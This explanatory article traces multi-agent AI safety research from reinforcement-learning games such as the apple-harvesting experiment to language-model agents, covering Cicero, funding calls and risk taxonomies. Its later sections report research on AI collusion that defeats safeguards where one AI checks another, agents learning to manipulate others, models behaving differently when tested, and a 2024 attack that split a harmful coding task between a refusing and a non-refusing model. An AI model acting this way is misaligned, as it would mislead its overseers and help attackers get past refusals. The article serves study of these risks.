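# The shift of multi-agent safety research from reinforcement learning to language-model agents

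## What multi-agent safety research was before 2023

Multi-agent safety research studies harms that arise when several AI systems interact, rather than harms caused by a fault in one system. Its basic question is why systems that each do what their users want can still produce a bad result together. Until about 2023, researchers mostly studied this by training small neural networks to play simple games with one another. Since then, most have worked with agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

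Suppose a dozen fishing companies each use a program to direct their boats, and each program does what its owner asked, which is to land as many fish as possible. The stock collapses even though no program malfunctions, because each company keeps the whole value of an extra fish and bears only a small part of the damage to the stock. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent with its own user, so that it pursues what the user intends, does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. They also describe how errors that are acceptable in isolation can compound across a network of agents, and how a group of agents can develop capabilities or goals that no single member has. Testing each system alone can miss these problems.

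### Games, equilibria and social dilemmas

The vocabulary comes from game theory and reinforcement learning. An *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule that determines its action, or the probability of each action, given what it observes. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after acting. In reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect more reward over time. A *game* is any situation in which each agent's reward depends on the other agents' actions as well as its own, so both chess and a fishery are games. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, though the outcome can still be bad for all of them.

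The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

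If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the row player more either way, so game theorists call it *dominant*, and the same reasoning holds for the column player. Both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium. AI systems that reason better or serve their users more faithfully do not avoid this outcome, because a system that maximises its own user's payoff will defect, and two such systems will get their users 1 each.

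*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the general conditions for a game to be a *social dilemma*. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the sucker's payoff which that cooperator receives. The game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The condition 2R > T + S means that players cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other. The payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 meet every condition, and players have both motives. In Stag Hunt, players defect only from fear that their partner will, and in Chicken only from greed.

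### How a reinforcement-learning experiment worked

In a payoff table, cooperation is a single yes-or-no choice. Leibo and colleagues, then at the London laboratory DeepMind, objected that real cooperation takes time, comes in degrees, and is a property of a whole policy rather than a single act. An agent also has to learn how to cooperate, which may be harder or easier than learning how to defect. So they built small video games with the incentives of a social dilemma and trained neural networks to play them. Training several agents at once in this way is called *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, or MARL.

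Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), an overlapping team, ran the experiment that best shows the method. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, they put twelve agents on a two-dimensional grid with walls and apples. The apples stand for any shared resource that renews itself, such as fish or pasture. At each time step, an empty apple site regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. If the agents strip a patch bare, it therefore stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the world resets. The agents can fire a "time-out beam" that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps.

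Agents earned reward only by collecting apples. Firing the beam or being hit by it had no direct effect on reward, though an agent collected nothing while absent and lost a little harvesting time when it stopped to aim.

Each agent had its own network, with two hidden layers of 32 units. That is minute by the standards of a language model, which has billions of adjustable numbers. The input was an image of the nearby squares, and the output was an estimated value for each of eight actions: four kinds of step, two rotations, firing the beam and standing still. The networks began with no knowledge of apples, walls or other agents. Both 2017 papers trained them with a form of Q-learning, whose core is one update rule:

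Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

Here Q(o, a) is the estimated long-run value of taking action a on seeing observation o, r is the reward that follows, and o′ is the next observation. The maximum is over the actions a′ available at o′. The bracket holds the difference between the old estimate and a new one that takes r and o′ into account, and α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. The discount factor γ, which was 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. To explore, the agents acted at random all of the time at the start of training and a tenth of the time by the end.

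Each of the twelve agents learned independently and treated the others as part of the environment. A separate line of work, opponent shaping, later dropped this simplification and let an agent account for how its actions change what the others learn.

The last step was to run thousands of episodes and measure what happened to the group. Because individual reward is a poor guide to how the group did, Perolat and colleagues defined four collective measures. *Efficiency* is the total reward of all agents per time step. *Equality* is one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual index of income inequality. *Sustainability* is the average time within an episode at which agents collect their rewards, so a late average means the apples lasted. *Peace* is the time agents spend in play rather than in time-out.

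The group passed through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered, picked up apples as they met them and left the stock healthy. Then they became good at harvesting and stripped the grid early in each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random. The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents had learned to shoot one another with a beam that put the target in time-out. With several agents in time-out at any moment, fewer were harvesting, and the apples could regrow. Efficiency ended slightly above its original level, while peace kept falling. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

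Who gained from such a recovery depended on which agents could fire the beam and on the layout of the map. When only one of the twelve agents could fire, it took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the rest exhausted the remainder of the map. When all could fire but walls made some areas easy to guard, inequality rose. The team also estimated the payoffs from policies that use the beam and policies that do not. Late in training, using the beam was the dominant strategy, so every agent fired in equilibrium, yet the group did best when seven agents refrained. This is the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma again, but here it emerged from learned policies instead of a predefined payoff table.

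Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps on two games. In Gathering, two players compete for apples and can zap each other. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. A larger network made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so extra capacity favoured the more complex behaviour in each game. A payoff table could not have shown this difference, because the learned policies' payoffs in both games can reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma. The result is awkward for safety because more capable agents are not reliably more or less cooperative.

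These experiments are useful evidence because the researcher writes the reward and so knows exactly what each agent is optimising, can change one feature of the world at a time, and can watch a behaviour appear that nobody programmed. But they are weak evidence about any particular product. Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents could not bargain, build consensus, reason about each other's thoughts or appeal to officials, as people who manage a real commons do. A network that has learned the apple game can play only the apple game, so studying a new question usually means building a new world and training again. Training in the older environments also took so much computation that Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a set of social-dilemma games in faster code in *SocialJax*. The older suites they mention include Melting Pot, which tests how trained agents fare with unfamiliar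 partners.

### From games to a research agenda

Perolat and colleagues wrote their paper for social scientists and reinforcement-learning researchers, and did not state making AI safer as a purpose. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the work a purpose of that sort. It proposed a field, *cooperative AI*, that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Eight researchers from DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the University of Waterloo prepared the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They included Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, who had worked on both 2017 experiments.

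Part of the case was that AI research had been studying the wrong games. Its celebrated successes, in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, were in two-player *zero-sum* games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. These games are mathematically convenient because a player can efficiently compute an optimal strategy with a worst-case guarantee, but they give the players no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues argued that such games are rare. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two actions each, counting only how each player ranks the outcomes, and the great majority contain some common interest. They also sorted multi-agent papers by keyword and counted citations. Work on purely conflicting interests accounted for about 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent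 research. They acknowledged that keywords are a rough proxy, but the gap is large.

Dafoe and colleagues also argued that alignment research gives too little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. They called alignment a "vertical" problem, in which a machine should serve the preferences of the human above it. Cooperative AI deals with "horizontal" problems, in which several parties have preferences that all count. The aim is to help the parties do well together, taking their preferences as given. Even if alignment succeeded completely and each machine shared its human's interests, conflicts between one human-machine pair and another would remain.

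The paper grouped the abilities that cooperation needs under four headings and illustrated them with self-driving cars. A car has to *understand* what other drivers want and believe. It has to *communicate*, for instance by warning the cars behind it of debris. It needs ways to make *commitments*, because a driver may let another car cross the lane only if that car is bound to keep moving. *Institutions*, such as congestion pricing, can improve the result for drivers as a group.

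Dafoe and colleagues gave a section of their paper to the objection that these abilities also serve bad ends. A group that cooperates well can shut others out or collude against them, and an agent that can make binding promises can also make credible threats. Funders later responded to this objection by favouring abilities that raise welfare across many settings over those equally useful for deception or coercion. Whether the two kinds can be separated in practice is an open question, since understanding another agent's aims helps with both.

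The agenda's methods stayed close to those of the 2017 experiments. It was written by researchers who described themselves as "especially impressed by and immersed in" deep learning and reinforcement learning, and from that standpoint it called for training environments in which cooperative abilities are necessary, learnable and measurable.

Funding followed within months. On 4 May 2021, a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research. According to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry, that Swiss nonprofit is now called Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's early list of prospective trustees included Allan Dafoe, the legal and economic scholar Gillian Hadfield, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Its first major grant, of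 $500,000, went to a game-theory laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers behind the MARL experiments also have roles at the foundation. Graepel is now a trustee, and the advisers include Leibo and Edward Hughes, another author of the 2020 paper.

### Cicero, between the two periods

The agents in the apple game had no language, though cooperation among people depends heavily on it. In the board game Diplomacy, by contrast, seven players negotiate as they compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, they talk privately in pairs and then all move at once. No promise is binding, but a player without allies rarely gets far.

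*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) describes Cicero, Meta's program that played the full game with people. Its explanation of why this was hard is relevant to MARL generally. In a two-player zero-sum game, certain algorithms that train by playing against copies of themselves converge on a policy that is unbeatable on average. That guarantee fails once cooperation matters, because the copies may settle on conventions that no human shares. The team had seen this happen with a self-play program that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy without messages but played poorly in games with several humans.

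Cicero therefore combined a language model with a planner. The team pretrained the language model, which had 2.7 billion parameters, on internet text and then trained it further on human games, about 40,000 of which included messages, for a total of about 12.9 million messages. The planner used the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player would do, assuming that players seek a high expected score but do not stray far from how humans usually play. In symbols, player i's policy π maximises u(π) − λ·D(π‖τ), where u is the expected score, τ is a policy that imitates human play, D measures the distance between the two policies, and λ sets how much weight that distance gets. The planner then chose Cicero's own moves and passed the language model an "intent", the moves planned for Cicero and for the player it was addressing. The language model wrote a message to fit the intent,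 and a series of filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined how much of Cicero's success came from negotiation. They ran two dozen further games with people, totalling more than 200 player-hours, and annotated the messages to separate the role of tactics from that of communication. Cicero again consistently outplayed its opponents, but it was limited at persuasion and deception, and they concluded that it wins through strategy. This fits Cicero's design, in which the planner chose actions using value estimates from reinforcement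 learning and the language model put those choices into words.

Cicero was also built to play only Diplomacy, and it relied on purpose-built parts and a large archive of human play. By contrast, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any large language model play the game with full negotiation.

### Language-model agents and their scaffolds

A language model by itself takes in text and produces a plausible continuation. A *language-model agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop, where it receives observations, keeps notes, takes actions and sees the results. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes these agents by their memory, the actions available to them and how they make decisions.

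The *scaffold* is the code around the model that supplies the memory, prompts, tools and rules for choosing actions. In the apple game, a scaffold would describe the nearby squares in words, add the agent's notes from earlier turns and a list of permitted moves, and send all this to the model. It would then read the reply, carry out the chosen move, record the result and repeat. The term is not used consistently. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the code that runs the loop the "harness" and use "scaffold" only for the additional tools and memory. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) says this distinction can't be maintained in practice, because programs reassemble the scaffold's contents while they run, and uses "harness" for everything around the model.

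According to Sumers and colleagues, older agents needed either handwritten rules or trial-and-error learning, and both made it hard to carry skills over to a new setting. Unlike a network trained from scratch, a language model has already learned a great deal about ordinary life from its training text, and it can attempt an unfamiliar task from a description. It can also bargain, promise, threaten and appeal to a rule, which covers most of what Perolat and colleagues listed as missing from their model. A researcher can set up a negotiation by describing it, without a training run.

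These systems are still trained with reinforcement learning. Reid and colleagues attribute much of current agents' skill to reinforcement learning that AI companies apply to their models, on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Unlike in earlier research, this training starts from a model that already has broad knowledge, and the researcher who studies the agent usually took no part in the training.

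This gives the researcher less control. Perolat and colleagues knew what their agents were optimising because they had written the reward. A language-model agent usually gets its goal as an instruction in ordinary language, and it also has tendencies from training that the experimenter did not choose and may not know about. Sumers and colleagues note that a model's behaviour is hard to analyse because its billions of parameters are difficult to interpret and its output is partly random. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to test questions are a poor basis for predicting what it will do inside a scaffold, where it receives longer and more complex inputs and its outputs have effects. Two agents with the same model but different scaffolds may behave differently, so an experiment has to specify both the model and the scaffold.

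## How the move to language-model agents shows in papers, grants and agendas

Publication records and grant lists show the move starting in 2023. Work on language-model agents then grew quickly, but researchers kept submitting papers and winning grants on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). A group of large funders did not rule out most MARL experiments until 2026.

### Counts of papers

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, drew an early curve of the growth in papers on systems with several language-model agents. They sorted the papers they had collected by application and counted each type at three-month intervals. The curve rises quickly, and they remarked that new applications were appearing almost every day. However, it covers only the papers they had collected and has no matching line for MARL. Their two main categories were problem solving,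 such as writing software, and world simulation, such as modelling a society or a game. They had no category for safety.

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger sample of 112 papers from the "Benchmark & Evaluation" part of a public reading list, which held more than 1,400 articles on language-model agents. The team chose papers from 2023 to April 2025 for their influence and popularity, so the number of papers doesn't measure growth, but the sample does show what the new experiments look like.

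Some of the growth was part of a wider move to language models across AI research. According to *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of work on the limitations of language models, the share of papers related to these models climbed from early 2023. By late 2024, it had reached 75% at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, and over 30% among the papers the survey collected from the preprint server arXiv.

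The best official figures come from AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. Authors submit each paper to a subject area, and the organisers publish the number of submissions in each. The table draws on three publications by IFAAMAS, the non-profit body behind the conference: *Proceedings of the 23rd International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* (2024), *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2025) and its 2026 successor.

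| Year | Papers reviewed | Submissions in the areas closest to MARL and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 847 | (Multiagent) Reinforcement Learning 242; Learning and Adaptation 70 |
| 2025 | 1,021 | Learning and Adaptation 278 |
| 2026 | 1,359 | Learning and Adaptation 385; Generative and Agentic AI 191 |

AAMAS added a Generative and Agentic AI area in 2026, and it drew half as many submissions that year as the Learning and Adaptation area. The call for papers on myhuiban's *Conference Information* page shows that Learning and Adaptation covered language-model topics in 2025, so its 278 papers that year mix language-model work with other research on learning. Learning and Adaptation received about a hundred more submissions in 2026 than in 2025, even after losing those topics. AAMAS's account of the 2026 meeting describes a workshop on adaptive and learning agents as among the most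 popular, with more than 170 participants.

The organisers call these numbers approximate because authors withdrew papers during the review. The 2026 areas add up to 1,541, well above the number reviewed. Of that total, the new area had about 12% of submissions and Learning and Adaptation had 25%. The area authors chose for a paper also doesn't show which method they used. A paper on a simulated society of language-model agents could go under Modeling and Simulation of Societies, while the new area's topics, listed on AAMAS's *Main Track* page, include training language-model agents together.

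None of these counts isolates safety research. On the AAMAS list, "verification and safety" is one topic alongside workflows, decision aids and instruction following. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in its 2024 strategy that "only a tiny fraction" of AI research capacity had gone into understanding and improving interactions between AI systems. The counts show that work on language models became a large branch of multi-agent research within about three years, but the grant records are a better guide to how much of that work concerns harm.

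### Grants and calls

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first awards went to game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). It announced $500,000 for Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, and the Center on Emerging Risk Research was to add $3 million. It also announced $200,000 for Christian Schroeder de Witt, who was joining Jakob Foerster's new group at Oxford and then worked mainly on deep MARL and interaction between people and AI.

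By December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed twelve grants. Judging by their project descriptions, three involve language models, and all three began in 2023 or later. In the earliest, Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine received $450,000 to build a test of how language models negotiate, deceive, model others and reason morally in conversation with people. Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman received $347,424 to measure cooperation among competing algorithms, in a project that covers both MARL and language-model agents. Max Kleiman-Weiner received $293,574 to study how cooperative norms emerge among self-interested agents, including language models that share a common resource.

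The foundation continued to fund MARL after these grants began. In 2024, it gave $140,000 to Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes for a MARL project in which one agent commits to a strategy to get the others to cooperate. Its July 2025 list includes a Harvard project that uses MARL to develop strategies for building coalitions in humanitarian negotiations and language models to extract information from the case files.

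The wording of the foundation's calls changed more than its list of grants. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, written for its own staff, lists the eight research areas the foundation named for 2025. The foundation gave high priority to two of them, evaluating the capabilities that matter for cooperation (what a system can do) and evaluating propensities (what it tends to do). In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, it asked for ways to measure such tendencies in "frontier AI systems", the most advanced models of the day. It remained open to MARL, but applicants had to justify why their results should hold for advanced agents in complex settings.

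That condition could also count against language-model studies, such as those of one model's quirks. In its guidance for *Research Grants 2025*, the foundation warned that a project is less likely to matter for future systems if it depends heavily on features of current systems that will soon change, and gave theory with very restrictive assumptions as an example.

In June 2026, the foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org in a funding call worth up to $10 million, with individual awards of up to $1 million. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes the call's subject as large populations of agents that many different actors build and deploy. By comparison, the new grants reported in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* came to £657,000.

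Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, excludes "toy systems". The funders define these as work that does not engage with frontier-model agents under realistic conditions, and give repeated payoff-table games and simple auctions as examples. Applicants can still propose such a game if they include a concrete and credible method for extending the results to agents that use language, tools and lasting memory. A proposal to rerun the 2017 apple-harvesting experiment with small networks would also need such a method.

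In 2025, funders accepted MARL if the applicant could argue for its relevance, and by 2026 they expected the subject to be language-model agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's seminars changed less sharply. None of the seven talks listed for early 2022 has language models in its title. By late 2025, the seminars included talks on whether language-model agents cooperate and on language models in economics, but two of the talks in May and June 2026 were about reinforcement learning.

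### The reasons for the move, and how well they hold

Language models appeal to researchers partly because they can talk and bargain without special training. Guo and colleagues also value the models' ability to play specialised roles, such as product manager and engineer in a software team.

An agent that can negotiate at once may still negotiate badly. La Malfa and colleagues describe failures in two early systems, both from 2023. In Camel, where two language models instruct each other, the models sometimes swapped roles, repeated useless instructions or exchanged messages endlessly. In MetaAgents, agents strayed from their assigned identities and claimed skills they did not have. Current models are much more capable, so these examples are poor evidence of how often such failures happen now.

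Better models have also changed the behaviour under study. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (September 2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation reports that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas that they play only once. Experimenters therefore cannot assume that models without special training will behave the same way from one generation to the next.

Another reason for the shift is cost, largely because MARL had become so expensive. In its summary of a £10,000 grant for work on opponent shaping, the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that related work rebuilt Melting Pot scenarios in a cheaper form so that more researchers could use them. When researchers use a language model, the AI company has already paid for the training.

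The saving holds for short experiments but can reverse in long ones. In the apple game, twelve agents each acted 1,000 times per episode. With one language-model call per decision, an episode would take 12,000 calls, and the original experiment ran for thousands of episodes. A small trained network makes the same decisions with very little computation. La Malfa and colleagues cite one method that cuts the text agents exchange by 28–73%, but it needs a compute-intensive round of reinforcement learning that does not carry over to other tasks. Schmidt Sciences invites work on smaller models that could stand in for frontier agents in simulations, which suggests that large populations of frontier agents are expensive to run.

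Funders favor research on language-model agents mainly because it is relevant to real products. Researchers can directly test the model inside a commercial assistant, whereas findings about a small network are hard to apply to one. Schmidt Sciences therefore asks for test environments that capture how frontier agents behave "rather than coarse abstractions".

Using the same model is not enough to close the gap. Cecilia Elena Tilli, who helps run the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants, argues this in the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (November 2025), subtitled "Why another round of Prisoner's Dilemma is unlikely to be helpful". Simple games are easy to score, but their results are hard to generalise. In complex games, cooperativeness is hard to separate from general reasoning ability. Language-model agents react strongly to the wording of a situation, even when the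 payoffs stay the same, and their training text probably included the classic games. Many agents pursued goals poorly when Tilli wrote, so one might cooperate only because it had not worked out how to exploit its partner. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Tilli proposes studying properties of agents one at a time. Researchers would first determine how a property, such as keeping commitments even when doing so is disadvantageous or being easy to exploit, affects interactions between agents. They would then measure how far a particular agent has that property. The article lists 27 such properties in five groups. Simulated dilemmas would still be useful for checking whether agents with known properties produce the predicted outcome. Tilli concedes that the approach could fail if the list omits or misdefines something important.

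Relevance is the strongest of the three reasons, but it depends on the setting as well as the model. A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is still a toy setting when the players are frontier models.

### The objection from older multi-agent research

The most thorough criticism of the new work came from an older field than deep MARL. Research on multi-agent systems goes back to the 1980s, and much of the earlier software was based on symbolic AI and predefined rules of behaviour, according to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares the older agents with those built on language models. La Malfa and colleagues, who include the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, argue that researchers have borrowed this field's vocabulary for language models without adopting its principles. They warn that progress on language-model agents may slow down if researchers revisit problems the older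 field has already addressed.

La Malfa and colleagues' first complaint is about social agency. In the older field, an intelligent agent reacts to its surroundings, takes the initiative and behaves socially, which means that it reasons about other agents' goals, negotiates with them and enlists their help. They accept that language models have the first two abilities but deny that they are natively social, because developers train each model alone to answer users, and then make several cooperate through a prompt, a fixed workflow or a controlling program. Some of the resulting "multi-agent systems" only take a majority vote among several answers. La Malfa and colleagues cite a survey in which 37% of failures came from poor coordination or misalignment between agents. This is a problem for safety research because cooperation scripted by the designer is weak evidence of what agents would do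 when their users' interests conflict.

La Malfa and colleagues also find the environments badly designed. Traditionally, a designer specifies an environment without assuming what sort of agent will enter it. Most of the 112 sampled papers that gave enough detail used environments that were deterministic, changed in discrete steps and showed each agent only part of the situation. The great majority presented everything as text. La Malfa and colleagues object that the agents are not deterministic, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Even if a safeguard always triggers on a certain event, its designer cannot guarantee how the agent will respond to it.

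Randomness alone is a weak objection, since the agents in the apple game also acted at random a tenth of the time. But Perolat and colleagues chose that rate themselves, whereas a researcher using a commercial model may not know where its variation comes from. Relying on text is a more serious limitation because it excludes robots, conventional software and anything else that does not communicate in sentences.

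One part of the complaint about communication is that most language-model agents take turns or run in parallel without interacting freely. Real agents act *asynchronously*. Each starts and finishes in its own time, so one may receive new data before it has dealt with the last batch. Older systems handle this by storing the new data or telling the sender to wait. An experiment in which agents take turns cannot reveal a failure that depends on timing. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that explicitly model or discuss asynchronous interaction, and most of these added it to tools that were not built for it.

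The other part concerns natural language, which is inefficient and ambiguous. "A car is coming" may be a simple statement or a warning to get out of the road. In older agent languages such as KQML, each message has a label for its purpose, such as informing, asking or committing. La Malfa and colleagues would use structured messages for routine exchanges and keep free text for cases that need it.

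Finally, La Malfa and colleagues criticise researchers for claiming *emergent* behaviour, meaning group behaviour that the members do not show alone, without measuring it. Of more than 60 papers that mention emergence, only a few define a clear metric, and most describe whatever the researchers found notable. The best of the earlier MARL work did define such metrics. For example, Perolat and colleagues defined four collective measures that another team could use to check whether the same pattern appeared. La Malfa and colleagues propose separating effects that follow from the agents' objectives, such as cheating a productivity score, from cases where a new objective arises that nobody specified.

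Wooldridge was more positive a year later, in a keynote at AAMAS 2026. In the abstract, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (2026), he recalls that the field began with the idea of a team of experts solving a problem that none could solve alone. He wrote that language models have "given new life to our old dream", though he also called agentic AI one of the most hyped areas of a hyped technology. As an example of success he gave DeepMind's co-Scientist, a system for scientific problems whose structure matches what the field envisaged decades ago. He also noted the rapid spread of MCP and A2A, two standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another, which partly provide the structured communication called for in the 2025 paper. The two positions are compatible, because Wooldridge welcomes the technology and objects to researchers ignoring three decades of work on how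 to organise it.

La Malfa and colleagues raise several counterarguments themselves. Companies build useful products with central controllers and simple workflows, and do not seem to need models with social training. Better memory and fewer invented facts may remove many of the faults. Biologists and economists also study emergence by observation, such as when they describe a flock of birds or a market crash. Researchers have since begun to supply some of the missing training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) surveys methods that train language models as members of a group, though few of these methods assign credit or blame to individual messages.

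A stronger reply for safety research is that if companies deploy agents that misread one another, depend on ambiguous text and fail when messages arrive out of order, safety researchers need to study those defects. A better-designed system that nobody uses would be a worse subject. Schmidt Sciences takes a similar view of the standards that connect agents. It says they tend to put usefulness ahead of security, but it asks applicants to test and strengthen them because replacing entrenched standards is harder.

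This reply justifies studying flawed systems, but the studies still need sound measurements. A team of agents under one company's controller is also a poor model of agents with different owners, however common such teams are commercially. The funders largely accept the criticism about emergence. Schmidt Sciences lists how to define collective goals and capabilities as an open problem, and finds that several existing proposals either need an infeasible number of observations and interventions or rely on abstractions that are hard to apply in practice.

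## Taxonomies of multi-agent risk and how they were made

Researchers who want to measure multi-agent failures first have to decide what counts as one. Since 2025, several groups have published taxonomies that sort possible failures into named categories. Most were made by experts who reasoned about what could go wrong, grouped the possibilities and looked for supporting cases. A good case can prove that a failure is possible, but hand-picked cases can't show how often it happens. Other researchers have drawn their categories from records of failed runs, which lets them measure how often each failure occurs, though only for the kinds of system they recorded.

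### Three failure modes

Later writers often define their own taxonomies by comparison with the one by Hammond and colleagues, a large group from universities, AI companies and non-profits who did not necessarily agree with every claim in it. The group included only risks that are new, much harder to handle or different in kind when there are several agents, so it left out the problem of aligning a single system with its user. Its 13 case studies come from real events, earlier research and three small experiments it ran itself.

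To sort the failures, the group asked how far the agents' objectives coincide and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Agents' objectives | People want cooperation | People do not want cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Miscoordination | Collusion |
| Partly shared | Conflict | Collusion |

The scheme leaves out agents with completely opposed objectives that people want to cooperate, because one such agent can gain only at another's expense.

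*Miscoordination* is a failure among agents with the same preferences over outcomes, such as members of a team that wins or loses together. Two agents that each want the same prize for themselves prefer different outcomes, so their failures don't count. In one experiment, the group trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles and another to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the researchers built in the incompatibility, the result shows that two competent drivers can fail together but is little evidence of how often they would.

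*Conflict* has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. It covers any outcome, among agents with partly shared interests, that could be changed to benefit at least one agent without hurting any other. An overfished lake and mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma both qualify, and wars usually do.

*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, usually secret and at someone else's expense. Earlier agendas for cooperative AI focused on helping agents cooperate, so this category was an addition. Collusion matters for AI safety because many proposed safeguards use one AI system to check another, and these safeguards fail if the two systems collude.

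Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because they come from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of skill.

### Seven risk factors

The three failure modes describe outcomes. Hammond and colleagues also list seven *risk factors*, which are mechanisms that can lead to them.

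*Information asymmetries* exist when one agent knows something relevant that another does not. In a simulated financial market, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit learned to manipulate a benchmark, which misled other traders about market conditions.

*Network effects* come from how agents are connected. For one experiment, the group had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer factual questions about each version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A check on any single rewrite could easily miss such a decline.

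*Selection pressures* determine which traits persist among agents. They include training and how developers and users choose which agents to keep. In one experiment with agents whose interests only partly matched, an agent learned to manipulate the others through a shared communication channel.

*Destabilising dynamics* arise when agents keep adapting to one another and amplify a disturbance. On 6 May 2010, for example, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it.

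Problems of *commitment and trust* occur when agents miss a mutual gain because neither can bind itself to its part of a deal. Dafoe and colleagues had warned in 2020 that the ability to commit has its own dangers. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated, but the system's automation left little chance of stopping a mistaken launch.

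*Emergent agency* means that a group has goals or capabilities that none of its members has. For instance, separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals might together be able to design dangerous compounds. Emergent agency is the only factor without a case study, and in 2025 the researchers knew of no example among advanced AI agents.

*Multi-agent security* covers attacks and weaknesses that appear when many agents interact. In a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, an attacker could use a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker model that did not. Either model alone produced the requested vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. The attacker succeeded 43% of the time by splitting the task between them.

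### Pricing agents as a worked example

German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, which uses data such as past prices, competitors' behaviour and the weather. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with some competition. They conclude that the programs had probably learned to collude. This evidence is indirect, since we cannot tell from margins what a program has learned.

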